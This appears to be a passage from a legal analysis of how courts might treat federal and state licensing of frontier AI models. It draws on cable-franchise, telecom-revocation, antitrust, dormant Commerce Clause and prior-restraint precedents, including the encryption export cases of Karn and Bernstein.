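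In *Preferred Communications, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1994), the Ninth Circuit struck down the city's one-operator rule for cable television. The city had already conceded that the utility poles could hold at least one more cable system. The judges accepted its evidence of disruption and safety hazards, but held that those problems could justify limiting the number of operators, not allowing only one. They also thought a lone operator was more likely to come under the city's control or to gain control over its regulators.

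Eleven years after Preferred first asked, the court ordered the city to open bidding for a second franchise. The court refused to award that franchise to Preferred because another bidder might be better qualified. It also rejected the claim for lost profits because nobody could know whether Preferred would have won the franchise or run it profitably, and Preferred received one dollar in damages.

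The judges said that rules about digging trenches and stringing wires would not normally raise a free-speech issue, but Los Angeles had created one by choosing, in a single decision, who would lay the cable and who would select the programmes. An AI licensing agency could make the same mistake if one official ruled on both the security of the servers and the model's answers in a single decision. A court may then apply the stricter speech standard to the whole licence.

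### *Turner* and the need for evidence

The standard for such cases came from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which reached the Supreme Court twice. A 1992 law required most cable systems to carry local broadcast stations, and larger systems to reserve up to a third of their channels for them. Cable operators complained that the government was choosing their programmes. Congress feared that operators would drop broadcast stations, which competed with them for advertising, and that viewers without cable would then lose free television.

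In 1994 a majority of the Court concluded that the rules did not favour any message, because they distinguished between speakers by how they reached viewers, not by what they said. Rules that favour some speakers over others trigger strict scrutiny only when they reflect a preference for what the favoured speakers say. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, using a version from a 1968 draft-card-burning case that also requires the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing speech.

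Four justices said the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would reduce them in a direct and material way. The record did not yet show how many stations were in trouble or how much cable programming the rules would displace, so the Court sent the case back.

After 18 months of further fact-finding, the Court upheld the rules in 1997 by five votes to four. Cable operators had met their obligations 87 percent of the time by using previously empty channels, so the burden on speech was small. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and it gave Congress considerable room to predict. It did not decide for itself whether broadcast television was in danger.

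For an AI licence, the evidence could include test results, documented security failures and an estimate of how many releases the licence would delay. A court would apply the *Turner* test only if it considered the licence a content-neutral burden on speech. A computing threshold appears to be content-neutral.

### The telephone company that wanted to sell television

A few months after the first *Turner* decision, a federal appeals court used it to strike down an outright ban on market entry. The ban, in the 1984 Cable Act, stopped local telephone companies from selling "video programming" directly to homes in their own service areas. They could still lease lines to unaffiliated cable operators, produce programmes for others to show and own cable systems elsewhere. The FCC had introduced the ban in 1970 because telephone companies owned the poles that cable firms needed. It feared that they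 would refuse access or overcharge, and would subsidise their own cable businesses with money from telephone customers.

The Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company (C&P) applied for a cable franchise in Alexandria, Virginia. The city refused solely because of the federal ban, and C&P and a sister company sued. They won in the trial court, and the government appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states.

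In *Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company of Virginia v. United States* (1994), the government first argued for the lenient review that broadcasters receive, because a town could support only one cable system. Judge Russell replied that *Turner* had rejected that argument. The government also said that C&P had accepted limits on its speech in return for a telephone monopoly. Russell doubted that the government could make such a bargain, and noted that states and cities had granted the monopoly, while Congress had imposed the ban. C&P wanted strict scrutiny because the ban silenced a very small group. The majority refused because the ban applied regardless of the programmes' content and Congress had singled out telephone companies for their control of the wires.

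The government's aims, fair competition and varied media ownership, were important enough for intermediate scrutiny, but the ban failed because it was too broad. Congress could have required equal access to poles instead. The ban also still let telephone companies use telephone revenue to build video lines and lease them out. At best, it removed what the government said was their main motive for doing so, the prospect of dominating the programming market.

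Congress had made no findings to support the ban, and nothing in the FCC's 1970 reasoning showed that it had considered milder rules. By 1992 the FCC favoured repeal with safeguards. Russell described one obvious alternative, which was to let a telephone company fill a fixed share of its channels with its own programmes and lease the rest to anyone who wanted them. He added that the ban left C&P no adequate substitute, because the company could reach its own customers by cable only if a competitor agreed to carry its programmes.

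Telephone companies brought similar challenges across the country, and by 1995 cases were pending in six other federal appeals courts. Solicitor General Days defended the ban in the Supreme Court, arguing in *Suggestion of Mootness* that catching hidden subsidies would take extensive supervision and auditing. He also argued that a new FCC order on waivers removed any constitutional doubt. The justices heard the case on 6 December 1995. Two months later Congress repealed the ban in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. On 27 February, in *United States v. Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone Company of Virginia* (1996), the Court vacated the judgment in one sentence and sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether it was moot.

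C&P got what it wanted, but later plaintiffs lost a binding precedent. They can still use the vacated opinion's reasoning, and the Fourth Circuit quoted the opinion in *Satellite Broad. & Commun. Assoc. v. Fed. Commun. Comm'n* (2001) while upholding a rule on which local stations satellite companies must carry. *Preferred* is a safer authority for a California developer because the Supreme Court declined to review the 1994 ruling and the Ninth Circuit covers California.

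### Chinese carriers and national security

In 2021 and 2022 the FCC expelled several Chinese state-owned carriers from the American market. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires a carrier to have authorisation before it operates a line. The FCC has given all carriers blanket authorisation for domestic service, but it can withdraw that authorisation from an individual company. An AI scheme that let everyone release models but let an official stop a particular developer would work similarly.

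China Telecom's American subsidiary also held specific permits for international service. As a condition of those permits, it had promised in 2007 to protect American records from unauthorised access and to notify the government of certain filings. In April 2020 several federal departments recommended revoking the permits. The FCC ordered the company to show why it should keep them, and the company filed 72 pages and 15 exhibits. The FCC then opened a full proceeding, took public comments and received another 62 pages from the company. It revoked the permits in November 2021.

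In the D.C. Circuit case *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the company called the danger speculative, but Judge Edwards wrote that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize". The company did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, that Chinese law required it to cooperate with state cybersecurity inspections, or that it could monitor and misroute American traffic. The judges also found that it had broken its 2007 promises, because its foreign affiliates could still access American records in 2021.

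The company demanded access to the evidence and a live hearing before a neutral judge. The court weighed the company's interest, the value of extra procedure and the government's interest in security. A live hearing helps when witnesses disagree about what happened, but the company disputed only the conclusions the FCC drew from agreed facts. The court therefore found that two rounds of written submissions and a round of public comment were enough. The FCC had also cited classified evidence but said its findings did not depend on it. The judges did not rely on it either, but they read it in private to check whether anything in it helped the company.

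In *Pacific Networks Corp. and ComNet (USA) LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2023), two smaller Chinese-owned firms, one of which sold international calling cards, challenged the FCC's revocation of their authorizations. They had filed responses of 37 and 84 pages, and the FCC had spent 62 pages explaining the security threat. The FCC also found that the firms had misled officials, for example with an ownership chart that omitted the Chinese government. The firms said that the FCC should have considered conditions short of revocation. The judges accepted the FCC's explanation that a security agreement would be worthless with companies it could not trust, because it could not monitor them fully.

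A third carrier challenged the FCC's authority to revoke, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the revocation by two votes to one in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). Although the Act expressly allows the FCC to revoke radio licences, section 214 contains no such clause. Judge Bea dissented because he thought Congress had not granted the power. Drafters of an AI statute can avoid this dispute by including an express revocation power.

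The Chinese carriers lost under a lenient standard and did not make the free-speech claims that helped Preferred and C&P, so their defeat cannot be attributed to national security alone. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) involved both national security and free speech. The Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut TikTok out of American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. Foreign control was central to that decision, so an American start-up could argue that courts should defer less to the government in its case.

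### A start-up refused an AI licence

Suppose Congress requires a licence to release a frontier model. A start-up applies to publish the weights of a model it trained on rented chips, and the Commerce Department refuses because its rules reserve licences for companies with at least $1 billion in assets.

The start-up would sue much as C&P did. If the court treated publication of the weights as speech, the government would have to show that releases by small firms pose a danger the asset rule would reduce, and explain why outside security audits or a compulsory testing period would not work. Merely asserting that small firms are careless would probably not be enough. If the court treated the release as ordinary business, the government would need only a conceivable reason for the rule, and the start-up would probably lose its constitutional claim.

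Winning would remove the asset rule and require the department to consider the start-up's application on its merits, but the start-up would still have no licence. It could not expect compensation for lost sales, partly because of the uncertainty that defeated Preferred's claim and partly because the federal government is immune from most damages suits of this kind.

Suppose there is no asset rule and the department tests the model. Its experts report that the model gave them usable instructions for making a virus more transmissible, and that the start-up concealed an earlier theft of weights. The department discloses these findings, accepts two rounds of written replies, considers whether a hosted version would remove the danger, and then refuses the license with reasons. Its position on fair procedure would be nearly as strong as the FCC's was in *Pacific Networks*.

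The start-up's best response would be to contest the facts. Its experts might testify that the instructions would not work, or its engineers might deny that any theft took place. The start-up would then have a much better argument than China Telecom had for a live hearing where it could question the department's witnesses. It would also have a free-speech claim, and the court might apply strict scrutiny because the refusal was based partly on what the model tells its users.

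The department might also fail to answer. Federal courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but they usually give agencies a lot of time, and the model could be obsolete before a judge ruled. A deadline in the statute would help the start-up more, especially if a missed deadline counted as approval, as it did under the 1938 drug law.

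## Antitrust and protectionism claims against licensing, from 1943

A start-up that a licence keeps out of the market will probably suspect the companies that already have one, which may have lobbied for the scheme, helped write its standards or paid the people who apply them. Courts seldom let a plaintiff use antitrust law against a licensing statute or the officials who run it. They are more willing to apply it to competitors who act as regulators, or who agree to hold back without statutory backing.

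### Officials, states and lobbyists

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (section 1) and monopolisation (section 2). A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses.

A federal agency cannot be sued under the Sherman Act. Flamingo Industries made mail sacks for the U.S. Postal Service, lost its contract, and accused the Service of trying to create a monopoly in sack production. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Act applies to "persons", a term that does not include the United States, and Congress had kept the Service part of the federal government even while allowing people to sue it. The Commerce Department, the licensing agency in the FRONTIER Act, has an even clearer case for immunity because, unlike the Postal Service, it would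 be regulating rather than selling a service.

States have had similar protection since *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California tried to raise raisin prices by making growers hand over most of their 1940 crop to a programme that controlled its sale. Brown, a grower and packer, sued to stop it. Chief Justice Stone assumed the scheme would have been illegal if private growers had organised it, but he found no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state.

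Stone also warned that a state cannot make private price-fixing lawful just by authorising it, and *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) set out a test based on that principle. California required wine producers to file resale prices and wholesalers to charge them. The Court held that private parties who restrict competition under a state scheme are immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out. California failed the second requirement because producers set the prices and no official reviewed them. A licensing scheme in which a state official personally decided on each AI licence would pass this test with little trouble.

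Companies that lobbied for the licence are usually safe from antitrust suits too. In the 1950s, a group of eastern railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public against long-distance truckers, partly through material that appeared to come from independent groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence legislation, even if the aim is to ruin a competitor. Later cases extended the rule to lobbying officials and agencies. The rule does not protect shams, in which a company uses the process itself to harm a competitor, for instance by filing baseless objections to delay a rival's application. So OpenAI and Anthropic could jointly ask Congress for a licence that only large firms can afford, and a start-up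 could not sue them under the Sherman Act for doing so.

### Competitors who act as regulators

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and non-dentists later offered it for less. After dentists complained, the state's dental board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop, and they did. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against the board.

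In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates needs the same state supervision as a private group to be immune from antitrust law. The supervisor must be able to veto or change particular decisions. If a state gave employees of the leading AI labs a majority on a licensing board, it would need an independent official to review each license denial. Without that review, a rejected developer could sue the board under the Sherman Act.

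Bodies that write technical standards have less protection than state boards. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with few changes. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes, and its allies recruited 230 new members solely to vote against plastic. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it had only tried to influence legislation, as the railroads had. The Court disagreed in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition, and because Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, had lost sales from the vote itself.

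A less overt form of the same abuse reached the Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society published safety codes for boilers. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the subcommittee responsible for the relevant code, and helped arrange an official letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable, although it was a non-profit and had gained nothing.

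The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could face claims like Hydrolevel's. They are private firms paid by the developers they judge, so *Flamingo* does not cover them, and *Parker* protects only schemes that states create. Unless Congress expressly exempted them, they would have to argue for an implied exemption, which courts accept only when the antitrust laws clearly conflict with another statute.

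A start-up would still have to prove an agreement, and a verifier that reaches a harsh conclusion on its own has not conspired with anyone. The evidence of an agreement would be much stronger if two leading developers had threatened to take their business elsewhere unless the verifier failed a rival, or had written the verifier's tests so that no open-weight model could pass. The start-up would also need to show a loss, such as sales lost to customers who refuse to buy without a good report, because a bad report would not block its model's release. *Noerr* would probably protect a verifier that sincerely reported a danger to the Secretary of Commerce.

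Payment by the developer creates a temptation to be lenient as well. Antitrust law offers nothing against that, because a lenient verifier excludes nobody.

### Rival labs that agree on a limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want rival labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

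No statute authorises such an agreement, and competitors who agree to limit how good their products become are taking a serious antitrust risk. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider that argument and left it for Congress. Judges normally weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition under the rule of reason, but that rule does not allow a defence that competition is itself harmful.

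The Justice Department has also sued an industry for slowing innovation. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers and their trade association of having agreed, since the 1950s, to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory. A judge might find the labs more sympathetic because they would be delaying a possible danger, while the carmakers were allegedly delaying a safety improvement. After *Professional Engineers*, that sympathy seems unlikely to become a legal defence.

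On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging labs to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed an antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in northern California. They argue that the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they seek treble damages and an injunction on behalf of a nationwide class.

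The plaintiffs contend that the companies made the agreement openly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying it was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs offer Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the risk and Altman's as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

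Public statements of support are weak evidence of a conspiracy, because section 1 requires a commitment to a common plan and companies can hold the same opinion without one. The plaintiffs may get more help from a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). But that work could have consisted of sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, which competitors can often do lawfully. The subscribers would also have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have become without the alleged slowdown. The court had not certified a class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

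The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had separately tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

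The usual form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a letter does not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. In Europe, the labs have nobody to ask for a waiver, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

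A licensing statute would avoid most of this antitrust risk. If Congress set the limits, a developer that obeyed them would not be making an agreement with its rivals. A cap on capability that would be illegal if developers agreed to it among themselves could therefore be immune from antitrust law if Congress enacted it.

### Protecting an industry as a legitimate purpose

An excluded entrant who cannot use antitrust law can argue instead that the licence violates the Constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection, because its only purpose is to shield established firms. If the case includes no free-speech claim, the court will apply rational basis review.

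*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how lenient that review is. Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor, although the work often required no medical judgment. Sellers of ready-made glasses were exempt. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the legislature might have thought the rule would encourage eye examinations, and Justice Douglas wrote that reform could take "one step at a time".

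Lower courts have since disagreed about whether a law can stand when its only plausible purpose is to protect businesses from competition. Several of the leading cases concern casket sales. Tennessee let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets, which funeral homes marked up by 250 to 600 percent, and the state shut down shops run by a pastor, Nathaniel Craigmiles, and others. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, struck down the rule. The court saw no link between a seller's training as an undertaker and the quality of a casket, and held that protecting an interest group from competition is not a legitimate purpose.

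In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the Tenth Circuit upheld nearly the same law in Oklahoma. The plaintiffs wanted to sell caskets over the internet, and a licence would have required 60 college credits and the embalming of 25 bodies. The majority held that a state may favour a local industry for its own sake unless a specific constitutional provision or federal statute forbids it. One judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and thought consumer protection was enough to justify the law.

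The Fifth Circuit then sided with the Sixth in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), after a board dominated by the funeral industry ordered monks in Louisiana to stop selling simple wooden coffins. The judges accepted that a state may protect an industry to achieve some other public benefit, but not as an end in itself, and they rejected each benefit the board proposed. The Supreme Court declined to review either *Powers* or *St. Joseph Abbey*, so the result still depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

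The D.C. Circuit's precedent is discouraging for anyone challenging a federal AI statute. Hein Hettinga sold milk cheaply outside the federal price system until Congress closed the exemption he relied on. In *Hettinga v. United States* (2012), the court threw out his case, although two of the three judges wrote separately to complain that courts give economic liberty too little protection. The Ninth Circuit is a better forum for challengers. In 2008 it struck down a pest-control rule that required a licence to deal with mice, rats and pigeons but not bats, raccoons or squirrels. The judges thought the exemption contradicted the state's own reason for requiring a licence.

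That last case suggests that a start-up should look for particular clauses to challenge, rather than attack the whole licence. Any of these courts would probably uphold the main provisions of a licence meant to prevent catastrophes, including the requirement that small firms pass the same tests as large ones, because its public purpose is obvious. A clause that exempted every model already on the market would be harder to defend if some of those models were as dangerous as the start-up's. A requirement that applicants have several years' experience of running a frontier model would also be harder to defend.

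### State frontier laws and the pork case

States have moved ahead of Congress on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to follow safety protocols and report incidents promptly. A bill before the Illinois governor in June 2026 drew on both laws and would also have an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies (Fortune, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identified published safety frameworks as the common core of the state measures.

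The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In December 2025 President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on this ground.

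A state law that exempted local developers would almost certainly fail in court. The existing laws apply wherever a developer is based, and California's falls heavily on its own companies. It is less clear how far one state's law may affect business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. California produces almost no pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. No justice accepted the industry's argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

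The industry's second claim, that the law's burden on trade outweighed its benefits, came closer to succeeding than the result suggests. Six of the nine justices thought courts could still strike down a non-discriminatory law on that ground, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because Justice Barrett, one of the five, believed judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral objection to cruelty. A court may find catastrophic risk easier to weigh against those costs, which could help either side.

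Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that the ruling does not protect state rules on AI training. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025), he reasons that farmers can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but a lab cannot run a separate training process for each state. One state's rule would therefore change the model that the whole country uses. He made the same case to a House subcommittee, adding that labs could not afford 50 different training runs (Frazier, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*). He proposes a federal statute that would suspend state rules on AI development, including licences for developers, for three years unless a state obtained a waiver.

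The argument is weak against SB 53. A developer can publish a safety framework for California without changing the model it sells in Texas, and writing a report costs little compared with training. The argument is much stronger against a state licence for training, especially if the state applied it to a data centre in another state. A state licence for release falls in between. A company that sells access through a website could try to block Californian users while it waited for approval, but a developer of open weights could not keep a published file out of one state, so it would have the best claim that California was regulating the whole country.

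### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of licensing often call it regulatory capture, meaning that established firms have bent the rules to their own advantage. On 15 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said that, in his personal opinion, they were seeking barriers to entry, but he did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

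Competitors who agree to hold back lose customers to firms outside the agreement, so a cartel works best when newcomers cannot enter. A licensing requirement could keep newcomers out. Even without a cartel, large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue, which is why Frazier expects badly designed rules to delay or exclude new entrants.

The labs' defenders can reply that a sincere safety pact has the same weakness, because the danger arrives anyway if three labs stop at a limit and a fourth does not. The legislation also puts many of its duties on the largest developers and spares small firms, which would be an odd choice if the aim were to exclude start-ups. One of the Chamber's experts, who is sceptical of exemptions, concluded from the developers' behaviour that the best policy was regulation in advance. A company's selfish reasons for supporting a rule are poor evidence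 about whether the rule is needed.

Courts will rarely decide whether a licensing law was meant to protect incumbents. Under *Noerr*, the lobbyists' motives are irrelevant to an antitrust claim, and under *Lee Optical* a judge can uphold a statute for a reason that no legislator gave. An excluded entrant's case will depend more on how the scheme works than on who asked for it. The entrant has little to attack if a public official applies published tests and must license anyone who passes them. But if its competitors write the tests and can change them after it applies, it has a plausible antitrust claim against them and a better chance of persuading a judge that the safety rationale is a pretext.

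## Export licences for encryption and the claim that code is speech, from 1979

A developer who makes only economic arguments against a licence will usually lose, so anyone refused permission to publish a model will also argue that the refusal restricts speech. American courts heard a similar argument in the 1990s, when federal export rules required a licence to post encryption software on the internet. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. One judge upheld the rules in 1996. An appeals court struck them down in 1999 but withdrew its opinion within five months. The government then relaxed the rules, and no higher court decided whether they had been constitutional.

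### Permission before publication

The modern law on censorship before publication begins with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and one judge had closed a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. Its publisher, Jay Near, could have started again only by satisfying a judge that the new paper was harmless. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for five of the nine justices, regarded this as censorship and held that the officials should sue for libel instead. He allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

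A few states still made cinemas submit films to censors in the 1960s. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and Maryland prosecuted him even though it conceded that its censors would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to start a lawsuit himself, with no guarantee of a quick ruling. The Court set out three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must last only for a brief, fixed period, and the court must decide promptly.

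A separate rule limits the official's discretion. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks on pavements if he thought a rack was not in the public interest. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the case that allows some plaintiffs to sue without first applying for a licence, the Court struck down that power 4–3. Publishers who depend on an official's goodwill may soften their coverage, and without criteria a judge cannot easily tell an honest refusal from a biased one. The Court had accepted almost the same phrase, "public interest", for radio in 1943, so a standard can be definite enough for Congress to delegate power under it but too vague for licensing speech.

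The Court later loosened the *Freedman* safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops and adult cinemas, three justices thought the city did not have to go to court to defend a refusal. They reasoned that its officials checked applicants' general qualifications and did not review particular films, and that applicants whose livelihoods depended on a licence had every reason to sue. Three others would have required all the safeguards. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) went further. Chicago required permits for large events in its parks and had refused some applications from a group campaigning to legalise marijuana. The justices unanimously held that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to a permit rule that ignores what the speakers will say. Such a rule needs only adequate standards and effective court review of refusals.

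If AI licensing officials check only a developer's security arrangements and computing power, the government has a good argument under *Thomas* that ordinary appeals are enough. If they test a model's answers and refuse a licence because of them, the developer could argue that the department must itself go to court quickly and prove its case.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In June 1971 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The government sought injunctions and lost in the Supreme Court, six to three, 17 days after the first article appeared. The majority did not agree on a single opinion. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Brennan wanted proof of harm comparable to endangering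 a ship already at sea. White and Marshall also pointed out that Congress had not authorised injunctions of this kind. A developer could not use that argument against a licensing scheme that Congress had enacted.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources, and it authorises injunctions to keep that information secret. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. He had read published material, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate. A draft reached the Department of Energy, which asked the magazine to leave out parts of it. The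 editors refused, and the government sued.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. The Progressive*. He found that the article could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let an amateur build one in a basement. He compared publication to the troopship example from *Near* and concluded that it met Stewart's test. He wrote that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly ruling against it would infringe freedom of the press but could be corrected later.

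The injunction lasted about six months. While the appeal was pending, researchers found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. On 16 September a small Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

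Government lawyers defending a refusal to license an AI model would probably cite Warren's reasoning, because he let the scale of a possible disaster make up for doubts about its likelihood. No appeals court reviewed his ruling, so it is not binding precedent. Warren was also ruling on a particular article, with sworn statements from experts about what it would reveal, so his decision gives more support to an emergency order against one tested model than to a rule that blocks the release of every model until an official has reviewed it.

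### A book and a disk

Until late 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Philip Karn, an engineer in California, tested that policy in 1994 with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the full text of several encryption programs. The department told Karn that he could export the book freely, but when he asked about a disk containing the same programs, it replied that he needed a licence.

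Karn sued, and on 22 March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. The arms export statute barred him from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the munitions list. On the First Amendment claim, he assumed without deciding that the programs were speech and upheld the rule under intermediate scrutiny, because the government wanted to stop foreigners from using the software regardless of the ideas it conveyed. He accepted that the disk could be treated differently from the book because a disk saves the user the work of typing in the code.

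Karn appealed, but control over civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department before the appeals court in Washington ruled. According to the Justice Department's later brief to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration without reversing or vacating Richey's 1996 decision. Other judges can still cite that decision but don't have to follow it.

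### Bernstein's four pages

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. He had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fixed-length code. Snuffle built an encryption system around an ordinary hash function, and he designed it partly to show that the rules were absurd. He described the method in an academic paper, a set of English instructions and a program of fewer than four printed pages.

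The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of the three. He sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that the paper was exempt. Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that the program was speech and, later that year, that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton then moved control of most civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules. Bernstein amended his complaint and won again in 1997. The courts suspended the injunction during the appeal, so the licence requirement stayed in force.

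The appeal depended on the difference between source code and object code. Source code is the text of a program in a language that people can read and write, such as C. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor can carry out directly. Most programmers never read object code, although some can.

On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for colleagues to test it. Bernstein had filed expert statements supporting this, and the government offered no evidence against them. Snuffle was an especially good example of code used to state an idea, because Bernstein had left out the hash function, so the published program could not encrypt anything.

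The government argued that source code was different from a blueprint or a recipe because it could control a computer without informing anyone. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it. She also thought the argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and that would not give the government the power to license talking.

The government also argued that the export rules applied to goods in general, like the building permit a newspaper needs for its printing plant. Fletcher rejected the comparison because the rules applied to encryption source code by name, and so regularly put scientists' work in front of a censor. Some people in the industry had already begun withholding their criticisms of the licensing system.

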